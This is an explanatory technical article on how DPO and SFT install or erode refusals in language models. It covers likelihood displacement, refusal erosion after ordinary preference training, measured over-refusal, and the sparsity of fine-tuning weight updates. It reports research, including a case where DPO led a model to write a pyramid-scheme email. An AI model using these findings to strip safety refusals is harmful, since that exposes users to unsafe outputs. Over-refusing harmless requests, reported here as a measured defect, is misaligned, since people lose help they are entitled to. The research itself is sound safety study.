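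The third test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which include refusals. But GPT-4, the grader, was told to pick the more helpful response, so we can learn little from the result about whether DPO taught the model to decline. The original evidence for DPO came from tests on sentiment, summaries and helpful conversation, and it may not apply to refusals.

### One refusal pair, followed through training

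The table shows two ways training could widen the margin to 4 for one pair, a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, with $\beta = 0.1$. The margin starts at zero because the model and the reference are identical at the start of training.

| | Start | Both responses fall | Refusal rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of the refusal | 0 | −2 | +20 |
| Change in log-probability of the harmful answer | 0 | −42 | −20 |
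| Margin $M$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Gradient weight $\sigma(-M)$ | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The loss and the gradient weight are the same in both cases, and the gradient weight has dropped to about one twenty-eighth of its initial value. By DPO's measure, the model has learned this pair. But in the middle column, the refusal is only $e^{-2}$, or 14%, as likely as it was. A refusal that originally had a probability of 30% would now have a probability of 4%.

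The harmful answer has also become less likely, so the missing 26 percentage points must have gone to other responses. These may be differently worded refusals, which would do no harm, or different harmful answers. The loss for this pair has no term for either, so it can't favour the refusals over the harmful answers. PPO offers some protection, because a model that becomes more likely to write a new harmful answer will eventually produce it during training, and the reward model can then give it a low score.

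### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for this effect, in which the preferred responses become less likely on average even though the loss goes down. Earlier researchers had often seen it and blamed limited model capacity, the SFT stage before DPO, or the use of many examples and long responses.

To rule out the last of these, Razin and colleagues trained three models on a single prompt with one-word responses. Llama 3, in its 8-billion-weight version, learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Most of that was harmless, since the probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. The result was worse when the two words had similar meanings. OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", and "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while "Yes" became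 much more likely. (Both figures are the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.)

It seems odd that training a model to prefer "No" should make it say "Yes". The explanation lies in the last matrix of the model, which has one row of numbers for each token. A token's score is the product of its row with the final vector. Suppose, for illustration, that each row has two numbers:

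| Token | Row in the last matrix | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | −1 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 10% | 46% |

DPO moves the final vector in the direction of the preferred row minus the rejected row, here (−1, −1). The dot product of each row with this direction gives the change in that word's score. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, as intended. But "Never" is the more negative of the two words in this example, so moving away from it also moves the vector away from negative answers in general, which raises the score of "Yes".

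The same thing can happen with whole responses and with every weight in the model. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability and $g_r$ for that of the rejected response. After one small step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r$$

The first term raises the probability of the preferred response. The second term lowers it as a side effect of making the rejected response less likely, and this effect grows with the similarity between the two responses because the same weights produce both. When the second term is larger, the probability of the preferred response falls.

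Razin and colleagues derived a score from this idea that is cheap to compute. It uses the final vectors at each token instead of gradients. If $H_c$ is the sum of those vectors over the preferred response and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation assumes that training can move each final vector freely, which is not true of any real model, so the researchers tested the prediction. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by CHES score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, while the preferred responses in the lowest-scoring pairs gained probability. The number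 of characters that differ between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the effect.

### When refusal pairs reduce refusal

Refusals tend to resemble one another, so refusal training is prone to damage from displacement. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They gave each model harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and sampled two responses to each prompt. They used another model to label each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and treated refusals as preferred. If both responses had the same label, they used a general reward model to choose the preferred one.

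DPO on these pairs reduced refusals, the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The pairs contained no reward for helpfulness that could explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and after DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote it. In the training pair, the preferred response began "I cannot write an email", the rejected one began "I can't help you", and both ended with the same offer of other help. The model could learn almost nothing from this pair except to make a certain kind of refusal less likely.

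Three changes to the training prevented the loss. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses and the effect on refusals.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO plus an SFT term on the preferred response | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on responses from many models, labeled by people | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
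| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

(For the last row, the researchers adjusted the CHES score for length, since long rejected responses otherwise score high.)

In the last row, the preferred refusals also became less likely on average, yet the models refused more. Most of the pairs that survived the filter paired a refusal with an answer that complied, so training the models away from the rejected response also trained them away from compliance. Displacement alone therefore doesn't make a model unsafe. The effect on safety depends on which responses gain the probability, and that depends heavily on how the two responses in each pair differ.

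When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, or only on pairs of two refusals, the refusal rate fell as it had with the full set. Comparisons collected for RLHF may therefore be risky to reuse for DPO. In Meta's safety data, only 18% of the pairs had one safe and one unsafe response. A reward model can learn from the other 82% without directly affecting what the language model writes, but DPO would train the language model itself on all of them. Meta's pairs may have had more contrast than the ones in this experiment, since two safe responses need not both be refusals, but that would need checking.

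The setup is also narrower than a commercial training recipe. The models trained only on harmful prompts, and mostly on pairs a careful developer would throw out. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general-purpose DPO, which has improved many models.

### Manacá-1B: a wide margin and no refusals

DPO can also fail even when the preferred refusals become more likely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to teach refusal to a small Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion weights. The model had already been through SFT on general instructions and complied with nearly every harmful request.

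The first attempt used pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, with no responses from the model being trained, and did not improve safety. The third attempt also failed. It trained a newer version of the model on about 28,400 pairs from another public dataset, along with a second set of preference data.

The second attempt is the best documented. Menezes and colleagues paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had actually given, so the contrast within each pair was strong, and trained an adapter on these pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. A run of 24 steps had almost no effect. After a run of 153 steps, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair, with an average margin of 1.03, but it refused none of the 16 harmful requests in the test.

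Menezes and colleagues reached perfect ranking accuracy, which only requires the margin to be above zero for each pair. They describe the margin itself as perfect, but a margin has no maximum. At a margin of 1.03, the loss is still 0.31 and the gradient weight is 0.26, about half its starting value.

The refusals had an average implicit reward of +0.85, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means that their log-probability rose by 8.5 on average. That leaves −0.18 for the harmful answers, a fall of 1.8. The preferred responses became more likely, so this isn't likelihood displacement. The gain may have been too small on the opening token to change whether the model refuses. If training spread 8.5 evenly over a 20-token refusal, each token would become about 1.5 times as likely. An opening "Sorry" with a probability of 1% would rise to 1.5%, and the model would still comply almost every time.

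Menezes and colleagues offer much the same explanation. DPO's training metrics compare two complete, prewritten responses, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates. If the model strongly favours compliance to begin with and the dataset is small, the metrics can improve without the behaviour improving.

The result comes from only 16 prompts, so at the usual 95% level it is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. The run was also short, and more steps or a higher learning rate might have worked. Still, the attempt shows that near-perfect ranking accuracy does not prove that a model has learned to refuse.

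### The same model after safety SFT

The project then switched to SFT on refusals, again with an adapter, now of rank 32. The SFT loss depends on the refusal's probability, not on how far that probability has moved from the reference model's. An opening token with a probability of 1.5% still contributes 4.2 to the loss, so training keeps raising its probability until the token is likely.

This worked almost immediately, but over-refusal then became the problem. Menezes and colleagues kept the same 1,539 refusals in all three versions and changed the data they mixed with them.

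| Version | Helpful examples | General examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 145 | 200 | 100% | 50.0% |
| v3 | 145 | 1,700 | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| v4 | 280 | 1,700 | 93.8% | 11.8% |

The extra helpful examples in v4 taught the model not to refuse people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. On a larger test of 218 harmful requests, v4 responded safely to 97.2%, compared with roughly 1 to 3% before safety SFT. The automatic test counted six responses as unsafe, but a manual check found only one clear failure among them. v4 also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests.

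A follow-up experiment held the refusals and helpful examples fixed and varied only the share of general data. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as that share rose from 10% to 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Each test used 34 harmless requests, so the final rise amounts to two requests and could easily be chance.

The second DPO attempt and the successful SFT run both used adapters, while the earlier instruction training updated all parameters. Because the SFT run succeeded, restricting training to a low-rank change did not by itself prevent this family of models from learning to refuse. The two runs used different model generations and different data, so they aren't a clean test of DPO against SFT.

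### What open recipes show

Experiments on a single safety dataset leave out most of what a real preference stage contains, so studying one requires a published recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024) notes that most successful post-trained models come with little information about their data, code or methods. Earlier open recipes, such as Tülu 2 and Zephyr-β, did well in chat evaluations but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. The Tülu 3 project aimed to close that gap and released its data and tools along with the models. It also reports negative results, which developers seldom publish.

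OLMo 3 is a newer open recipe whose stages are easier to compare on safety. As the first section described, its share of unsafe answers fell sharply with SFT and rose again after DPO, even though about 9% of the DPO pairs came from safety datasets. The other 91%, included for other reasons, could make a model lose some of its refusals even if the safety pairs work as intended.

### Refusal erosion from ordinary preference data

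*Similar Models Learn Differently* isolates that possibility by using DPO data that does not target refusal. Its models learn to refuse from safety examples in the SFT data, then go through DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which reward general helpfulness. The study defines refusal erosion as the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO.

The models branched from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-weight model, saved after training on 49 billion tokens of text. Each branch was then trained on 500 million tokens of one kind of text before SFT. After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks, and the safety-text branch refused 88.2%. DPO then greatly reduced refusals, and the table shows how many percentage points each branch lost.

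| Benchmark of harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts. It made the refusals learned during SFT harder to lose, but it did not make the models refuse more after SFT. Neither mathematical text nor a second kind of web text made the refusals harder to lose.

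The order of the training text also mattered. Two further branches were trained on the same safety and web text in opposite orders. DPO worsened AdvBench results by 2.6 points for the branch trained on the safety text last, and by 12.7 points for the branch trained on it first.

Refusal also fell when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web branch lost 16.9 points and the safety branch 6.1, although they learned the arithmetic equally well. DPO and reinforcement learning both penalise departures from the reference model on the prompts in the training data. If those prompts are about arithmetic or everyday tasks, little prevents the model's responses to harmful requests from drifting.

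DPO also changed the weights of the two branches by almost the same amount. In one run of each, the average layer's weights moved by about 0.17% of their size, and the two figures differed only in the fourth digit. The size of a weight update is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal it removes. These runs appear to have trained all the weights, since the researchers measured changes in the layers' own weights and list no adapter among their settings.

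The protection shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0 when the researchers added the same amount of safety text at 504 billion tokens, and to about 0.5 at 4 trillion, where that text was a tiny fraction of the model's training data. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

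The figures also depend on the preference data. With about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena instead of UltraFeedback, and a third as many training steps, the web branch lost 9.1 points rather than 32.2. The models that started from 4 trillion tokens still refused almost all of the AdvBench requests after DPO. Losses of 30 points are thus specific to small, lightly trained models under a particular recipe. The refusal counts came from a simple search for phrases such as "I cannot", but a trained classifier gave the same result on 97 to 99% of responses.

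### How much refusal DPO installs

In these cases, SFT installs most of the refusals, and DPO then adjusts how often they occur. Safety SFT raised Manacá's refusal rate from almost zero to nearly 100%, and the OLMo-2 models reached almost 90% before DPO. DPO often changed refusal rates by a large amount, but the largest changes were decreases, such as 41 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its training prompts and 52 points for the OLMo-2 web branch on XSTest. DPO clearly added refusals in the filtered experiment by Razin and colleagues, but those models already refused most harmful requests before DPO.

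In DPO's derivation, the optimal model is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied up or down. A response that the reference model almost never gives therefore needs a very large factor before it appears in practice, while refusals that SFT has already made common need only a small one. This suggests that DPO is well suited to shifting the boundary between refusing and complying, provided that each pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant response.

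The claim that DPO can't install refusals from scratch is much stronger, and there is little evidence for it. Three attempts failed, all on one family of small models, and detailed training figures are available for only one of the attempts. DPO might still work with a larger dataset of contrasting pairs, or with a longer run that trains all the weights.

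## Released checkpoints compared: how many weights training changes

SFT and DPO affect refusals differently, and they also change different numbers of weights. Developers of open models often publish a checkpoint (a saved copy of all the weights) after each training stage, so anyone can subtract one checkpoint from the next to see which weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues did this for public models trained with seven reinforcement-learning and preference methods, including PPO and DPO.

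### Counting the changes

They define update sparsity as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

where $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $n$ is the number of weights, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. A difference of 0.00001 or less counts as zero. In the six-weight toy model from the first section, training changed two weights, so its update sparsity was 4/6, or 67%. The term describes the update and not the model. An unchanged weight still takes part in every calculation.

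In the main comparison, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning or preference training. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in Tülu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tülu 3 70B. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models where its effect was measured, including both sizes of Tülu 3.

In absolute terms, DPO changed about 1.5 billion weights in the smaller Tülu model, nearly as many as Manacá has in total, and about 3.4 billion in the larger one. SFT changed roughly 7 billion of the smaller model's 8 billion weights.

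Long training can leave most of a model's weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 86.0% of its weights stayed the same.

Comparing only the start and end of a training run misses weights that change and then return to their original values. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from the middle of a run for one model trained on mathematics. About 20% of the weights were different at the end of the run, and another 8% had changed and then returned.

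### Why a fixed tolerance misleads

The tolerance of 0.00001 is meant to allow for limited numerical precision, but it is a poor fit for bf16. bf16 can store 128 evenly spaced values between neighbouring powers of two, so the gaps are wide for large weights and narrow for small ones. The smallest change it can store is 0.0039 near 0.6 but only 0.0000076 near 0.001. The second figure is below the tolerance, so a weight near 0.001 can move to the next storable value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* gives a more extreme case, in which a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still counts as unchanged, although it has moved by about 134 of the gaps found at that size.

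The fixed tolerance can also count a weight as changed when its bf16 value is the same. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than the tolerance, but both round to 1024 in bf16. This can only happen if at least one checkpoint stores weights more precisely than bf16. Both checkpoints are in bf16 for the models here, so the tolerance can only overstate the share of unchanged weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried much smaller tolerances, the smallest of which nearly gives an exact count of changed weights. In this table, KTO is a preference method that trains on single responses marked good or bad, and GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other.

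| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The effect varies by model. DeepSeekMath barely moves, while Eurus drops from the top of the list to the middle. The number of changed weights rises from 3.4 billion to almost 9 billion in Tülu 3 70B, and from 1.5 billion to 1.9 billion in the 8B model. A version of Mistral 7B trained with ORPO, a preference method, has only 53.2% of its weights unchanged even at the default tolerance, below the range in the main comparison.

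*The Path Not Taken* replaces the fixed tolerance with a relative one. It counts a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are the stored values before and after training. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical values pass.

By this test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and code, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The better measurement therefore still shows a difference between the two kinds of training, though the figures for reinforcement learning are often lower than the first study suggested. In one 8-billion-weight model that went through both stages, SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5% unchanged. When developers trained two copies of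 the same 14-billion-weight base model to similar mathematics scores, 18.8% of the weights were unchanged in the SFT copy and 68.3% in the reinforcement learning copy.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later count that kept the old tolerance, also includes two of these checkpoints. For DeepCoder, a small coding model, the unchanged share is 45.5% by the relative test and 70.3% by the fixed one. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, it is 53.8% and 77.4%. The results differ by 24 to 25 points depending on the test, so figures from different studies are hard to compare unless they use the same one.

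In most released models, SFT updates are dense and reinforcement learning updates are sparse, but there are exceptions. The same count by Wu and colleagues includes an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged, and DPO changed almost all the weights in some models, for reasons covered in the next section.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that DPO left 39% of the attention and MLP weights in OLMo 2 1B exactly unchanged, and the final reinforcement learning left 52%. Both figures are well below those for Tülu 3 8B. This fits an observation by Mukherjee and colleagues that larger models in a family tend to have sparser updates, although OLMo and Tülu come from different families. The size of each update is more informative here than the count of unchanged weights. The SFT update was 9.8% as large as the weights, and the two later updates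 were each under 0.5%.

Comparing released checkpoints can mislead if the fine-tuned model was trained from a different base checkpoint, a problem Altaf ran into with OLMo 2 1B. The released SFT version's weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of the base model, whereas a model and its fine-tuned descendant usually score at least 0.99. An earlier checkpoint on a side branch scored 0.995 and was evidently the real starting point. By one of Altaf's main measures, the difference between the unrelated pair looked much like an ordinary fine-tuning update, so the mismatch would have been easy to miss without checking cosine similarity.

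### Spread across the network, and nearly full rank

In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed by layer and matrix, one trained with DPO and one with reinforcement learning, training changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every layer and in nearly every matrix within a layer. But the normalisation weights, a small set that rescales each token's vector, hardly changed. Wu and colleagues found the same in their models, and also found few changes in the matrices at the two ends of the network, which convert tokens to vectors and vectors to scores.

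Within a matrix, the changes are less evenly spread. *The Path Not Taken* compared five reinforcement-learning runs from one starting model and found that the changed weights in the attention matrices formed stripes, filling some rows or columns and leaving others unchanged. The stripes appeared early in training and stayed in the same places as more weights changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix. For Tülu 3 8B after DPO, the average was 99.8% of the maximum. Sparse and low-rank are easy to confuse, since both sound like "small", but an update can be either one without the other:

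$$\Delta W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0&0&0\\0&0&-0.2&0\\0&0.1&0&0\\0&0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \Delta W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first update changes 4 of 16 weights, so its sparsity is 75%. No row is a combination of the others, so its rank is 4, the highest possible. The second changes every weight, but all its rows are the same, so its rank is 1. A rank-1 adapter could produce the second update exactly, but not the first.

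This also suggests why the 99.8% is less surprising than it looks. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 4,096 changes, or 0.02% of the entries, are enough for full rank if each row and column contains one. Tülu 3 8B had changes in about 19% of entries, or some 3 million per matrix of that size, which would give nearly full rank unless they followed a very regular pattern.

Altaf makes the same point with measurements. In a half-billion-weight model, a simple count of directions gave 97% of full rank for an SFT update. It gave 99.6% for the difference between two random sets of starting weights, which is pure noise. A count of this kind barely tells the two apart, because it gives a very weak direction the same credit as a strong one. The stable rank corrects for this:

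$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values, the strengths of the directions from largest to smallest. $\Delta W_1$ has singular values 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so its rank is 4 but its stable rank is 0.15/0.09, or about 1.7.

For noise, the average stable rank was 43.6% of the maximum, compared with 9.7% for the SFT update and 5.3% for a DPO update. Each update had a few strong directions and many weak ones. An update can therefore be nearly full rank even when most of the change lies along a few directions. In the released OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update were stronger than rounding error alone could make them, so much of its nearly full rank may come from rounding in the stored weights.

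### Retraining only the changed weights

If training leaves most weights unchanged, those weights may not need to be trainable. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO on Tülu 3 8B and with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. They first trained all the weights and marked the ones that changed. They then trained again from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero at each step.

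The second model did at least as well as the first. With DPO, it averaged 41.9 on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3 for the first model. With PRIME, it scored 72.2 on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8. None of the tests included refusals.

They also report that the two models ended up with almost the same weights, with 94.0% agreeing within the usual tolerance after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME. Much of this agreement is automatic, because unmarked weights stay at their starting values in the second run and, by definition, stayed within the tolerance of those values in the first. If the DPO run left about 81% of weights unchanged, as in the released model, then only about two thirds of the marked weights matched across the two runs.

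At a tolerance of 0.0001, ten times as wide, every weight agreed. But that tolerance is wider than the gap between neighbouring bf16 values for any weight below about 0.016, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how much of the original update would also count as no change at that tolerance. The test scores are therefore better evidence than the matching weights.

The marked weights may not be special, because training randomly chosen weights can also work. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) drew 20 random sets, each with 1% of a model's weights, and trained only those by reinforcement learning. Nearly all the sets matched or beat training on all the weights, both on mathematics problems and on a task of sorting names, even though any two sets overlapped very little. Performance collapsed only when they trained fewer than about 0.01% of the weights.

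Their models were small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and the 1% runs used a learning rate a hundred times higher and broke down more often than full training did. Still, if training a random 1% of the weights is enough, the retraining experiment's success with a chosen 20% doesn't show that the choice mattered.

Choosing well may help all the same. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, selected weights before any training, using a quantity called the Fisher information:

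$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y|x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The average is over prompts $x$ and the model's own responses $y$. A weight has a high $F_i$ if small changes to it strongly affect how likely those responses are. In a 1.7-billion-weight model that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, the top 0.1% of weights by this score achieved 85% of the improvement from full training, and the top 5% achieved 99%. Random sets of weights did considerably worse at every size.

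That conflicts with Adewuyi and colleagues, who found that random sets were sufficient. The two studies used different models and settings, and the much higher learning rate in the earlier study may partly explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues note that more than one subset may support learning.

These experiments concern which weights need to be trainable, not which ones are responsible for a behaviour, and none of them tested refusal.

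### Do different runs change the same weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs by computing the share of one run's changed weights that also changed in the other. If the overlap were due only to chance, that share would equal the share of all weights that the other run changed. The seed in the table is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples.

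| What differed between runs A and B | A's changes also in B | By chance | B's changes also in A | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm (DPO and PRIME) | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The sets of weights that two runs change overlap 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as they would by chance. But even when only the seed differed, about 40% of the weights that one run changed were unchanged in the other.

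*The Path Not Taken* reports a similar excess overlap among its five runs, which used different data and algorithms. In the matrices of one middle layer, the weights that both runs in a pair changed made up 55% to 60% of those that either changed, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. Chance may be too low a baseline, because a given change is more likely to alter a small weight's bf16 value than a large one's. Two runs would therefore overlap more than chance predicts even if they had learned nothing in common. The paper did find that small weights were over-represented among those that changed.

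Two runs can also change the same weights in unrelated ways. Suppose one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, 0, 0) and another by (+1, −1, 0, 0). Both change the same two weights, but the dot product of the updates is zero, so they are at right angles. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point and found that the updates were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. When they averaged the weights of two such models, performance fell, whereas averaging two SFT models improved it.

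A control that Altaf ran with DPO raises a more pointed doubt. He trained one copy of a half-billion-weight model on 10,000 ordinary preference pairs. He trained a second copy on the same pairs, but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, leaving no consistent preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the first model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is no better than guessing.

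The two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank. Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, where 1 means identical. Two ordinary DPO runs with different seeds and data samples overlapped by 0.28, and random directions by 0.02 to 0.04. So what the runs shared came almost entirely from the text and the training procedure rather than the preferences.

The model was small and learned the preferences only modestly, and half of the control's pairs were the same as in the real run. But if the result applies more widely, a part of the update that recurs across runs may not be the part that encodes the new behaviour. The same would apply to refusals, which DPO also teaches through the order of the responses in a pair.

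### The missing count for safety training

Most of the models above were trained on general preferences, mathematics or code, and nobody appears to have published a count of the weights that safety training alone changes. *The Path Not Taken* examines two models trained with DPO and a related method to follow instructions, but reports the geometry of their updates, not the share of weights left unchanged.

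*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) provides the closest measurement, comparing the sizes of updates after safety training in two chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. DPO produced much smaller updates than SFT on refusals. Full-parameter training produced much larger updates when the training data mixed general examples with the harmful prompts. The 0.17% per layer figure in *Similar Models Learn Differently* also measures size.

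The size of an update doesn't determine how many weights changed. Size is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so moving one weight by 0.1 gives the same size as moving a hundred weights by 0.01 each.

If SFT on refusals behaves like most other SFT, it changes nearly all the weights. The models in the previous section acquired most of their refusals during SFT, so the figures for Tülu 3 would describe only the later stage that adjusts those refusals. This is an extrapolation from the general results, but a direct count would be easy. One could train one copy of a model on refusals alone and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then compare both with the original bit by bit.

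## Why most weights look unchanged: rounding, step size and training data

In reinforcement learning, nearly every weight receives a non-zero gradient at every step, yet most weights in the released model have the same value as before training. Researchers have offered four explanations. The first is that the number format rounds small changes away. The second is that the structure of the pretrained model steers changes towards certain weights. The third is that training on text close to what the model already writes requires little change. The fourth, which applies only to DPO, is that the loss subtracts one response's gradient from another's.

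### Steps too small to store

Miahi and Belilovsky found non-zero gradients for about 99% of weights, but in the same runs about 99% of weights kept the same bf16 value from one step to the next.

The arithmetic for a single weight shows how both can be true. Near 0.02, the gaps between bf16 values are about 0.00012 wide. A weight that starts at a stored value therefore has to move more than half a gap, or 0.00006, before it rounds to the next one. Adam sets the size of each step:

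$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are Adam's running averages of the weight's gradient and of its square. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction has size 1 and the weight moves by the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these runs. The weight needs about 20 such steps in the same direction to reach a new stored value. With Adam's default settings the fraction cannot exceed 10, and even a step that large would be less than half the gap between stored values.

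The gaps between bf16 values are wider for larger weights, so a weight above about 0.0008 will normally keep its value through a single step at this learning rate. In the five models Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95% to 98% of weights were above that size, and the median size was between 0.010 and 0.018.

Whether small steps add up depends on how the developer stores the weights. If training keeps the weights only in bf16, each step that is rounded off is lost, and even a thousand of them leave the weight unchanged. If training also keeps a 32-bit copy, the steps add up in that copy, and the bf16 value changes once their total is large enough. Miahi and Belilovsky kept a 32-bit copy for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and more than 99.4% of the bf16 values still stayed the same at each step.

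If rounding is the cause, larger steps should leave fewer weights unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky found this when they raised the learning rate, although training became unstable above about 0.000005. They saw the same effect at the start of each run, when the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights began near 100%, fell to about 98% just as the learning rate peaked, and then settled at 99% to 99.5%. They attribute the later rise to Adam's two running averages, which take time to come into balance. *The Path Not Taken* also reports that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate.

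A finer number format should have the same effect as a larger step. Hu and colleagues added two formats, FP16 and FP8, to their comparison of 32-bit and bf16 weights in one GRPO run:

| Format | Gap between stored values near 0.02 | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000000002 | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 0.000015 | 2.4% |
| bf16 | 0.00012 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | Much wider | 0.07% |

FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The gaps between adjacent FP16 values are an eighth as wide, and about four times as many weights changed in FP16 as in bf16.

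In the most direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) trained in 32-bit precision throughout. According to *The Path Not Taken*, the sparsity mostly vanished and the model did no better at its task. Miahi and Belilovsky say the sparsity vanished entirely. Either way, the changes that bf16 hides seem to have added little to what the model learned.

### Why small steps fail to add up

Rounding can explain why a weight looks unchanged after one step, but it is a weaker explanation for a whole training run. If training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, 20 steps in the same direction are enough to change a weight of 0.02, and training runs last for hundreds or thousands of steps.

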